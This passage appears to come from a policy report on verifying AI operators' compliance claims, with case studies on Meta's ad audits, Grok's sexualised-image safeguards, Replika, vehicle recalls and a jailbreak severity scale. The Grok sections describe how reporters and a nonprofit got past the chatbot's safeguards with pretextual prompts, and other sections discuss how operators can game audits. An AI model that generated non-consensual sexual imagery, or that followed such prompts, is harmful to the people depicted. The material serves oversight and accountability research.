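Guidehouse tried to fill this gap for the fifth report by creating 10 million fictional users and 10,000 fictional housing ads, having Meta run them through its process, and comparing Meta's output with its own. This is a sensible way to test a method without reading real people's records. It can expose a faulty formula or a biased sample, but it cannot show what happened to the real ads.

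The invented data also showed how much compliance results depend on technical settings. Meta doesn't record its users' race, so it estimates race from a person's surname and area, and assigns a user to a group if the estimated probability passes 50%. Guidehouse reported that the literature supports thresholds of 50% to 60%. By the firm's own calculation, 54.2% of the fictional ads were within the 5% variance limit at a 50% threshold, but only 12.9% were at 60%.

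That drop exaggerates the effect on real ads, since many of the invented ones were very close to the limit. With a 60% threshold, the parties would presumably also have negotiated lower targets. Still, Guidehouse could only confirm that 50% was a reasonable choice, and that choice affected the invented results more than any error the firm was looking for.

Meta adds random noise to its race estimates so that nobody can identify individuals from the totals. In the same test, this noise counted against Meta by lowering average coverage at the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. Guidehouse evidently learned more about the system through repeated reviews. In its first report, it relied on Meta's own analysis to conclude that noise would not, on average, raise coverage. By its fifth, it had identified two situations in which noise could raise coverage. It found that the first situation had not arisen,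 and accepted the second as a reasonable result of how the method handles ads with few impressions.

The fifth report also contains a technique that other auditors should copy. Some of Meta's samples of users were too small, and some ads had impression counts that differed between the sex and race calculations. Guidehouse treated all the affected ads as failures and recalculated coverage. The largest drop was from 83.8% to 83.0%, against a target of 80.1%. Since the doubtful data could not have changed the outcome, the firm didn't need to determine whether it was reliable.

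### What the measure left out

Meta could meet every target without showing one more housing ad to anybody who had been missing out. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, identify three weaknesses in the terms:

- The measure counts impressions, not people. If an ad is displayed 600 times to 600 men and 400 times to 40 women, ten times each, the split is 60% to 40% and the variance in the example above is zero.
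- Meta could level down. Suppose an ad originally reached 800 men and 200 women, once each. Cutting the men to 300 would also produce a split of 60% to 40%, without reaching one more woman.
- Meta could apply the VRS only to small advertisers. Coverage counts ads, so an ad with a million impressions carries no more weight than an ad with 2,000.

The terms allow these things, and the researchers' argument doesn't depend on Meta having done them. When they tested the VRS with real ads, they found that it reduces variance but raises what advertisers pay for each person they reach.

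The coverage targets also did not limit how far the remaining ads could miss. From December 2023, 39% of the larger ads could exceed the 5% limit for race, and 19% could exceed the 10% limit. The measure covered two characteristics, while the Fair Housing Act also protects religion, disability and families with children. It also used the advertiser's targeting as its baseline, so if a landlord aimed an ad only at a mostly white suburb, a mostly white audience would produce a variance near zero. Other clauses restricted targeting options, but Guidehouse's job was to verify the coverage figures.

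So Guidehouse's verdicts can all be correct while the discrimination that led to the lawsuit partly continues, mostly because of flaws in the terms. An authority that has one chance to negotiate a measure should let outsiders look for ways to satisfy it without fixing the problem before signing, much as it would have a red team attack a safeguard.

The agreement ran to 27 June 2026. After that, it no longer required Meta to keep the VRS, pay a reviewer or keep Special Ad Audience out of housing ads. Five more reporting periods should have followed the fifth report, but the department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no later reports. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced a plan to extend the VRS to job and credit ads, where the settlement gave the reviewer no role.

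### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook had an outside assessor long before the housing case, and that arrangement failed more seriously. In 2012 the company settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have it independently assessed every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, with the FTC's approval. PwC had to judge whether Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

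In 2014 and 2015, a personality quiz by the academic Aleksandr Kogan collected data on the roughly 270,000 people who installed it and on their Facebook friends. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people may have been affected. PwC found Facebook's privacy controls adequate in its assessment for February 2013 to February 2015. It reached the same conclusion for the following two years, although Facebook had learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015.

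PwC need not have written anything false. An assessment of this kind starts from the company's own list of controls. For example, one control might require every developer to accept a policy against passing on users' data. If the assessor samples some developers and finds that all of them accepted it, the assessor correctly reports that the control is working. But if no control on the list covers checking what developers do with the data afterwards, the assessor doesn't test whether anybody checks. Kogan's app got the friends' data through a permission that Facebook offered to developers at the time, and the transfer to Cambridge Analytica happened outside Facebook's systems. The published assessments are heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what PwC tested.

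Random sampling can also miss a serious breach. If an assessor examines 150 of a platform's 50,000 apps at random, the chance that the sample includes one particular app is 0.3%. A sample of that size is good for finding common faults, as in the earlier arithmetic for testing a correction, but the breach that matters may happen only once. An assessor looking for rare, serious breaches should start with the riskiest cases, such as the apps that collect the most data.

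An order can reduce these risks by requiring the assessor to look for what the operator's list omits. The FTC did this in 2019, when it fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a new order. Assessors may no longer rely primarily on what management tells them, and must gather facts, sample and test for themselves. The FTC can also remove an assessor. By making these changes, the FTC in effect admitted that the 2012 arrangement required too little. Even so, no assessor's report can guarantee that a company has disclosed everything.

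### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Neither Facebook case shows how much an auditor's independence matters, because nobody can rerun either one with a different auditor. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes close to that kind of test. Industrial plants there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

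Working with the regulator, the economists took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The other half kept the old system. Under the new rules:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians went back to a random share of the auditors' measuring points and took the readings again.
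4. In the second year, auditors whose reports matched the rechecks more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the standard for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, as would be expected if auditors had made up numbers so that plants would pass.

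Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the difference came mainly from the incentives and not from a few dishonest firms. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the cuts concentrated among the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

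The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Randomly assigning auditors without rechecking their work might have achieved much less, and so might rechecking the work of auditors whom the plants still chose.

### What carries over to AI

The old Gujarat system had the same basic conflict of interest as an AI audit in which the operator chooses and pays the auditor, and there is little reason to think AI auditors would be immune to it. New York City also lets employers choose who audits their hiring tools for bias, and the state comptroller's staff found potential problems at many companies whose audits the city had mostly accepted.

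Random assignment is harder to apply to AI because it needs a pool of competent auditors with no ties to the operator. Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure smoke, but far fewer organisations can test a frontier model's safeguards, and some of them already work for the developers. Anthropic, for instance, engaged Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan for Fable 5.1. An authority that excluded every tester with a past client relationship might have nobody left to assign, so excluding only those with a current contract is more realistic.

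Central payment of auditors transfers well to AI systems. The operator could pay a fixed fee to the authority or an escrow agent, who would pay the auditor when the report is delivered, whatever it concludes. The fee has to cover the cost of a thorough audit, which for an AI safeguard may take weeks of expert time.

Rechecks may be easier for AI than for smoke, because smoke disperses but an operator can store the tested version and every prompt and answer. A second tester could draw 50 of the hypothetical chatbot's 500 test prompts at random and grade the stored answers again. If the first auditor had graded 10% of all the answers wrongly, the chance of catching at least one error would be over 99%. If it had graded only 1% wrongly, the chance would be about 40%. The second tester should also send some of the prompts to the system again, because no one can tell from the stored answers alone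 whether the first auditor tested the right version. A different answer proves little, since a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time.

An AI system also changes faster than a factory. A factory has to install equipment or burn less fuel to cut its emissions, while an operator can tighten a classifier on the morning of an audit and loosen it that evening. Auditors therefore need change logs as well as test results, and some tests should be unannounced.

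The largest difference between pollution audits in Gujarat and AI audits is measurement. Particulates had an agreed measure and a legal limit. Many AI risks have no agreed unit, so two honest auditors could reach opposite verdicts and a recheck could not show which was wrong. The Meta targets avoided this by fixing a formula in advance, but the formula left out much of what mattered. Random assignment and rechecks make auditors report truthfully on whatever the order requires them to measure, but don't affect whether the order requires the right measurements.

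Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because a regulator that could punish them received honest reports. An honest audit of whether Anthropic kept its commitments to the Commerce Department would have less effect, since Commerce could only complain or bring back the licence requirement.

### Audit duties in 2026

Meta accepted a stronger kind of auditor in August 2026, when a federal judge approved its settlement with 29 states over alleged harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026), Meta and a committee of the states will choose the auditor together. The auditor will evaluate how Meta carries out measures such as removing users under 13, offering teenagers a feed without personalised recommendations, and limiting their daily use by default. It will also review Meta's plans for fixing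 material gaps, issue reports and publish executive summaries.

The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) adds that the auditor has broad access to company information and can contact the attorneys general directly. It therefore doesn't have to wait for its next report, or for the company's comments on a draft, to raise a problem. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reported that whistleblowers and others saw the auditor as a key element, though nobody thought the provision perfect. New Mexico won its own case against Meta, but its court order has no equivalent provision.

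AI developers have made a much weaker promise. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor after a bad report without breaking any law. It therefore does little about the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed.

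An Illinois bill, SB 315, addresses audits of AI developers. In California, a 2025 bill, AB 1405, proposed a public registry in which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency and through which people could report an auditor's misconduct. A registry would help an authority find auditors and avoid those with a bad record, and the authority could also use it to choose an auditor by lot. But if the operator still chooses and pays the auditor, registration does not remove the auditor's reasons to be lenient.

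## Comparing claimed with observed compliance

Most public evidence on whether operators keep their promises comes from reporters, charities and local officials who use the system like any other customer, and little comes from auditors. These testers see less than an auditor does, but the operator neither chooses nor pays them. Their results are evidence against an operator's claim only if the test and the claim cover the same product, place and time, and often they don't.

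### How to make the comparison

Anybody with an account and some patience can follow these steps:

1. Write down the operator's exact words, the date and the product they refer to. "We have restricted image editing" is a weaker claim than "users cannot edit images".
2. Decide before testing what result would contradict the claim. A single success refutes a claim that something is impossible. A claim to block 99% of attempts needs hundreds of attempts.
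3. Fix the version, date, country and type of account, and note whether the test uses an app, a website or another route.
4. Run the same tests before and after the correction.
5. Count every attempt, including the ones that end in an error message.
6. Publish the failures next to the claim they contradict, with the operator's reply.

The fourth step is the hardest because the old version is usually gone by the time anyone thinks of testing it. Unlike an authority, reporters can't order the operator to keep a copy, but they can start testing as soon as a scandal breaks. If they miss that chance, they can run the same prompts through competing products, which shows whether a working safeguard is feasible but not whether the operator improved its own.

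Outsiders cannot lawfully test some claims. Anyone who checks whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children risks committing a crime, so only a legally authorised tester can check a promise that it won't.

### What X and xAI promised about Grok

People can use Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, through a separate app, the website Grok.com, a chat function inside X, and @grok, a public account that replies to posts on X. A limit on one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

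Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit pictures posted on the platform. Many used it to undress women in pictures, and some to undress children. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026).

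On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that the separate app still let people generate pictures without a subscription.

In its next announcement, on 14 January, X said it had stopped the @grok account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying subscribers. It also promised to block all Grok and X users from creating such images in places where they are illegal, according to news copy republished by LexisNexis. This block would cover every way of using Grok, not just the @grok account, but X did not name the places.

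By then Indonesia had become the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia had followed on 11 January. The Philippines also blocked it that month. All three restored access after hearing from the company.

| Country | What the company offered | Terms of restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Written commitment: stronger technical protection, limits on some features, stricter internal enforcement, incident response | Ministry verifies and tests the measures, and may suspend Grok again |
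| Malaysia | Confirmation that the required security measures were in place | Continuous monitoring; firm action on any breach |
| Philippines | Commitment to improve safety measures | Few details public |

Malaysia's communications regulator changed its test for ending the block. *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok* (Yusof, 2026) reports that when the regulator imposed the block, it said the block would last until effective safeguards protected women and children. It had already sent notices to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January. Later that month it met X's representatives on a Wednesday and lifted the block that Friday. In a statement carried by the national news agency Bernama, it relied on the company's explanations and "initial confirmation" that the measures had been "implemented", though implemented safeguards may still be ineffective. The regulator may have tested the measures without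 announcing it, but The Sun Malaysia reported that it did not specify what they were.

Indonesia chose its words more carefully. It began restoring access on 1 February, about three weeks after the block. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, said X's written commitment was "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process" (Mint, *Grok deepfake controversy*). His ministry would verify and test the measures continuously. If it found "inconsistencies or further violations", he said, it would act, "including suspending access to services again" (The Independent, *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision*).

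This reservation clause is fairer to the operator than the one in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, because it depends on what the ministry finds rather than on changed circumstances. But the published terms set no test, threshold or date, and no results of the ministry's tests are publicly known. Even less is publicly known about the Philippines. Geo News' *Indonesia lifts ban on Musk-owned Grok chatbot under strict conditions* (2026) reports only that the Philippines lifted its ban after X said it was committed to better safety measures.

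### What reporters found in January

*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested Grok after X had announced the new limits. They gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. As a cover story, they told Grok that the people were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. The Irish Examiner's longer version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives the counts.

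| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first round, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they told it that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. They gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every time. A working safeguard was therefore feasible in January 2026, at least against requests as blunt as these.

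xAI repeatedly replied with the words "Legacy Media Lies". Neither company answered detailed questions, including whether they had changed Grok between the rounds. The reply disputes no particular result, so it gives a reader no reason to doubt the counts.

The share fell by about 14 percentage points, which is weak evidence of improvement. With samples this small, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 17 points either way, so Grok could have become slightly worse or much better. A tester needs about 140 prompts in each round to detect a fall from 80% to 65% four times out of five. It is also unclear whether the reporters reused the first batch of prompts, and the two rates are not comparable if the second batch was milder or harsher. There is much stronger evidence that the rate was still high in late January, when Grok was probably complying with more than half of such requests,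 even allowing for chance.

The count also depends on what a tester treats as a refusal. Grok failed to produce the requested picture 24 times across the two rounds, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the other 17, it gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew somebody else. An operator could report that its safeguards stopped 24 of 98 attempts, while a critic could count only seven and attribute the rest to malfunction.

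Reuters found that the public @grok account was no longer producing sexualised images in the same volume, which supports X's claim about that account. The images Reuters obtained came from the Grok chatbot, where X had promised to block such images only where they are illegal. A lawyer the reporters consulted said that users who create non-consensual sexualised images in Britain can face prosecution. A London-based reporter got pictures of a male colleague in a bikini from the chatbot. That comes close to directly contradicting X's promise, though X could argue about what British law covers.

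The tests are weak evidence about Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines. X may have blocked the images only in those countries, and nobody appears to have published a count from any of them. Indonesia restored Grok two days before Reuters published, but the figures from London and New York should at least have given its ministry a reason to repeat the test in Jakarta.

### The Amsterdam judgment

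A Dutch court soon had to make a similar comparison. Offlimits, a nonprofit that combats online sexual abuse, wrote to X and xAI on 4 February demanding that they stop Grok from undressing people without their consent. It received no answer at first and sued.

The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permits non-consensual intimate images of real people, or sexual images of children. They claimed that stringent technical safeguards on pictures of real people in revealing clothing had been in force "globally" since at least 20 January, and that stronger safeguards for minors had been in place since about 4 January.

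When the two sides met on 9 March, Offlimits said its tests still got past the safeguards but gave no details. The lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. The request was reasonable, and any tester should record all five. On 11 March Offlimits sent examples it had produced since the meeting, and wrote that both free and paid accounts still worked. One example was a sexualised video made from a photograph of a real man. Offlimits said Grok had not checked for his consent, and the companies did not dispute this.

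The companies answered that they had repeated the prompts and that the chat function inside X had refused them. The judge found this insufficient. A later refusal is weak evidence when answers vary between attempts. If a safeguard lets 30% of attempts through, it will still block all of five attempts about 17% of the time. The operator also had time to block those particular prompts, and it may have accessed Grok by a different route. Testers who share their prompts should therefore withhold some.

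The judge found further problems in the companies' own statements:

- They claimed that Grok could not produce sexual images of children, but also argued that nobody can technically guarantee 100% compliance.
- Their list of protected routes included the website and the functions inside X but apparently left out the separate app.
- They had not tested prompts that gave an age under 18, because the law forbids it. They therefore had no test results behind their categorical claim.

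On 26 March the court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing or offering child sexual abuse material in the country. Two X companies may not offer Grok on the platform while it breaks the first ban. One of them, the Irish company that runs X in Europe, also may not offer it while it breaks the second. All three companies must confirm in writing how they have complied. Each faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day or part of a day of non-compliance, up to €10 million per company.

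Offlimits (2026) interprets the order as a worldwide ban because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. The court limited its ban on undressing to people who live in the Netherlands, but the ban would apply worldwide in practice if xAI cannot tell Dutch residents from others. No penalty payment or appeal has become public.

One video was enough because the claim was absolute. If xAI had told the court that its safeguards block 98% of such requests and shown the test, Offlimits would have needed hundreds of prompts to challenge the figure. The judgment dates the letter to 6 March in one place but elsewhere treats it as written on 9 March, the day Offlimits made the video. This matters little because the companies still maintained their denial in court on 12 March.

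In this preliminary ruling, the judge found reasonable doubt about the safeguards and required the companies to dispel it, but did not find that anybody had lied. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, also stresses that the companies had failed to show that their measures worked. An authority could similarly put the burden of proof on the operator by writing it into the terms of return.

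### Claims after March

In April, after an NBC report, X's safety team stated that it prohibits users from generating non-consensual explicit deepfakes. The team was describing a rule that users can break, and did not claim that the software prevents them from generating such images.

In June the magazine WIRED looked through hundreds of public Grok.com links and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of women who had not consented, including celebrities and a member of the US Congress. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. The site does not show when users made their images, so some may be older than the January safeguards. The finding therefore shows that xAI was hosting the material in June, but it is only partial evidence of whether Grok would still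 make it.

Clubic, a French technology site, reports in *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* that WIRED also gave other systems two prompts taken from Grok. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused both, and Gemini accepted one. That week, Canada's privacy commissioner published preliminary findings of a lack of evidence that xAI's measures worked.

xAI has not changed its position. In its autumn lawsuit against a Minnesota law on AI-generated nude images, it told the court that Grok's image tool has strict safeguards against making them of real people. It has also begun to sue users who get around those safeguards, according to News.at's *US-Gericht stoppt KI-Nacktbild-Verbot nach Klage von Musks*. Those suits suggest that some users succeed, but not how many.

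The table sets the main claims against the tests that bear on them.

| Claim | Where it applied | Outside evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January: @grok no longer edits real people into revealing clothing | One account on X | Reuters: the flood of images from the account had stopped | Mostly supported |
| 14 January: no such images where they are illegal | All Grok and X users, in unnamed places | Reuters: a London reporter got pictures of a colleague in a bikini | Probably contradicted in Britain |
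| 6 March: stringent safeguards worldwide since 20 January | Website, chat function in X, @grok | Reuters: 29 of 43 prompts worked on 27–28 January | Hard to reconcile, unless the reporters used the app |
| 6 March: Grok does not permit intimate images of real people without consent | The same three | Offlimits: a video on 9 March | Contradicted, in the court's provisional view |
| Commitments to Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Those countries | No published test found | No verdict |

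### Replika in Italy

In July 2023 Luka claimed to have met the Garante's conditions for Replika, including the age gate and the waiting period for anyone the gate turned away. The Garante accepted the claim but later checked it, and recorded in its April 2025 decision that the age checks were still deficient.

The weaknesses appear to have been simple. Users could change the date of birth in their profile after signing up, without any check, and could avoid the waiting period by opening a private browser window.

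Luka may nevertheless have told the truth in 2023, since it could have had the gate and waiting period that the conditions required. The weaknesses may also have appeared later, because companies often redesign their sign-up pages and nearly two years passed between the claim and the decision. In July 2023, a member of the Garante's staff could have checked the gate in an afternoon by entering a child's date of birth, trying again in a private window and then opening the profile page. Comparing the results with those of the same test in 2025 would have shown whether Luka had weakened the gate or whether it had never worked well.

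### Two recalls without a suspension

Two American vehicle recalls are useful comparisons, although in both cases the cars were corrected without being taken off the road. The maker of a defective vehicle has to remedy the defect, and it can often fix a software fault by sending an update while customers keep driving.

In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless taxis passing buses that had stopped for children. In November the school district counted 19 such violations since the start of the school year and told Waymo that five had happened after the company reported updating its software. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars and said they had all received the corrected software by 17 November. The district recorded further violations that winter.

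The five violations are limited evidence that the update did not end the problem, because some may have involved cars without the final fix. The district's letter was dated only three days after Waymo's stated completion date. The later violations are better evidence, but they don't show whether the update helped, since Waymo's cars may have met stopped buses thousands of times. To find out, the district and Waymo would have to count those encounters before and after 17 November and record the software version each time.

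The bus cameras are a nearly ideal source. They run all day on ordinary routes, the driverless car's operator has no control over them, and their footage is judged by the same standard whether the car has a human driver or not. Chatbot failures mostly happen in private, and nothing comparable records them.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars. Their driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA had found that drivers often didn't. Tesla's update added more prominent alerts and further checks on the driver's attention.

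In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another, called a recall query, into whether the remedy was adequate. It listed 20 crashes in cars that had received the update and cited its own preliminary tests of updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had meanwhile released further updates, outside the recall, to address related problems. It is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion.

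Some crashes were to be expected among two million cars, so the 20 crashes after the update don't by themselves show whether the remedy worked. If the same cars had had 40 comparable crashes over the same distance on Autopilot before the update, 20 would be a large improvement, but if they had had ten, the remedy would have failed. The regulator needs the distance driven on Autopilot in each period, which Tesla is best placed to supply, so even an outside check of the remedy depends partly on the operator's data.

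### Why claims and observations differ

A gap between what an operator says and what others find usually has one or more of five causes.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The failure occurs in a product, place or group of users that the claim left out | Grok's subscribers-only rule applied on X but not in the app |
| Later change | The claim was true at first, and the system or its settings then changed | Tesla owners could reverse part of the remedy |
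| A test unlike real use | The operator's test passes while ordinary use fails | The companies reran Offlimits' prompts through one route into Grok |
| Differing definitions | Both sides agree on what happened but classify it differently | A bikini picture may count as sexualised but not as intimate |
| False statement | The operator knew otherwise when it made the claim | Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report |

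An investigator should check the scope, dates and definitions first, because this mostly requires rereading the claim and the test. Comparing the tests takes longer, since the investigator has to find out what the operator ran. Facebook's assessors, for example, tested the controls on the company's own list, but the breach happened outside those controls.

Showing that a statement was knowingly false takes evidence of what the operator knew, such as logs, internal messages or a video, and outsiders almost never have it. Without that evidence, the companies' denial to Offlimits is better described as an overclaim. They hadn't tested everything it covered, but that doesn't show they knew it was wrong.

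The causes often combine. The rerun of Offlimits' prompts was unlike real use and also narrow, since it apparently tried one route into Grok. A tester can also cause a gap. Reuters asked for bikini pictures, so an operator that had promised only to block nudity could fail that test and still keep its promise. Published results should therefore always include the prompt type and the exact words of the operator's promise, so that readers can judge whether the two match.

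Most claims never reach this stage. For Anthropic's commitments on Fable 5, the commonest outcome was no verdict, because nobody outside could test them.

### Why the known cases give no rate

The cases above can't show how common non-compliance is, though they make it look normal. Outsiders test systems that have already caused a scandal, and editors are more likely to run a story about a broken promise than one about a system that complied.

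Suppose 100 operators promise a correction and 20 break the promise. Reporters test 15 of the 100, chosen because of complaints, and find that 12 broke it. The published record then shows a failure rate of 80%, when the true rate is 20%, and misses the other eight operators that broke their promise.

Favourable results are sometimes published, as when FAR.AI published one for Fable 5 because it reported on every model it tested. To find the true rate of compliance, an authority would likewise have to test every operator subject to conditions, or a random sample, and publish the passes along with the failures. So few AI systems have returned from a suspension that it could test them all.

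## Responding when a condition is broken

An authority that tests every returned system will eventually find one that fails. It then has to decide whether the operator broke a condition, how serious the breach is, whether the operator is at fault, and what response fits. An authority that skips to the last decision may shut down a system over a minor fault or impose a fine that a court overturns.

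### Establishing a breach

A system can fail without its operator breaking any condition. Suppose someone finds a new jailbreak that makes the hypothetical chatbot write exploit code. Clause 4 of its terms gives the company 72 hours to tell the regulator and 14 days to block the jailbreak or switch off code-writing. If the company meets both deadlines, it has complied, however bad the jailbreak was. But if it loosened its safeguards without giving the regulator a chance to test them, it broke clause 2, even if no user obtained exploit code.

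A serious jailbreak may justify an emergency restriction even if the company has broken no condition, and a reservation clause that covers changed circumstances allows one. The regulator should then make clear that it is responding to the danger and is not alleging a breach. Punishing a company for a jailbreak it reported on time gives it a good reason to report the next one late.

### Rating the seriousness of a jailbreak

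Days after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, written with its Project Glasswing partners to give developers and governments common terms for describing jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners and reports that the scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

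The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four criteria.

| Criterion | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output at expert level, or output that greatly speeds up experts | Nothing that existing tools don't provide |
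| Breadth: how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Many | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The model does most of the work | The attacker needs time and skill with language models |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get the technique | Already public | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

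The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher but never lower, for example if no quick fix exists or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the comparison with existing tools using Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before it was known would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two more of the company's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and a basic database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

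By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably also rate CJS-0, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. A government might object that this rating is too convenient for Anthropic, which published the scale within weeks of the order. The scale's first criterion repeats the company's main argument against that order. Amazon, the investor that reported the jailbreak, helped draft the scale. The criterion may still be right, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm.

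Officials would have better grounds for objecting to the moving baseline. If every developer's safeguards weaken together, each developer can point to the others, and the ratings fall even as the danger rises. The discoverability criterion also treats a technique as safe once a trusted reporter keeps it secret, though a foreign intelligence service could find the same technique and tell nobody. Lutnick's stated concern was diversion to such users, and no criterion measures who can reach the model. Adding the scores is also a problem, because a jailbreak with the top score for capability gain and zero on the other three criteria can have the same total as one that is mildly worrying on all four. The scorer can raise the level in such a case, but a government would want to know who the scorer is.

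CNAS had proposed a process run by the government on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The two agencies would also receive all new reports of jailbreaks, reproduce and rate them, pass the results around the government and decide what to make public. CNAS also uses four criteria:

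- Universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- Depth: whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself.
- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is, with abilities that are already available at the low end.
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

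Both lists compare the jailbreak with what attackers can already do. Depth has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's scale, and it matters more as models work for longer without supervision. CNAS also matches responses to the rating, from patching the jailbreak, through correcting the safeguards more widely and limiting access to users with a verified identity, to ending public access. The government could meanwhile help likely targets strengthen their defences. But CNAS sets no points or thresholds, so two officials could agree on all four criteria and still disagree on whether to take the model offline. A government could have CAISI do the scoring on a published scale and let the developer challenge the result, but CAISI, with a budget of $10 million, probably has too few staff for this.

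### Deciding who is at fault

An operator should have to correct a dangerous fault no matter who caused it, but blame matters for the punishment. Under the GDPR, for example, an authority can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023.

OpenAI used that ruling in its defence against the Italian fine. It argued that it was a research organisation that had not planned to run a major consumer service, and that it had improved its practices quickly once ChatGPT grew. Garante Privacy replied that a company can be at fault without knowing that it is breaking the law, if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. It also rejected a shortage of staff or money as an excuse. It classed every infringement as negligent rather than intentional.

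In March 2026 a Luxembourg court confirmed that Amazon had violated the GDPR but annulled its €746 million fine because the regulator had not assessed whether the company was negligent, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). An authority should therefore ask for evidence of fault while it investigates a breach, such as change logs, internal warnings and the names of the people who approved a release. It should treat concealment more severely than the original failure, because monitoring depends heavily on what the operator reports.

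### Choosing a response

The authority's legal powers limit its choice, but most of the possible responses fall into five groups.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to correct | A first or minor breach, especially one the operator reported | Costs the operator little |
| Daily penalty | The operator can correct the fault but is delaying | Usually doesn't cover the days before the order; a cap ends the pressure |
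| Fine | The breach has ended, or the operator profited from it | Slow, and open to appeal |
| Partial restriction | One function or group of users creates the danger | The operator must be able to separate that part |
| Renewed suspension | Serious harm is likely before a correction, or milder responses have failed | Hurts users who did nothing wrong |

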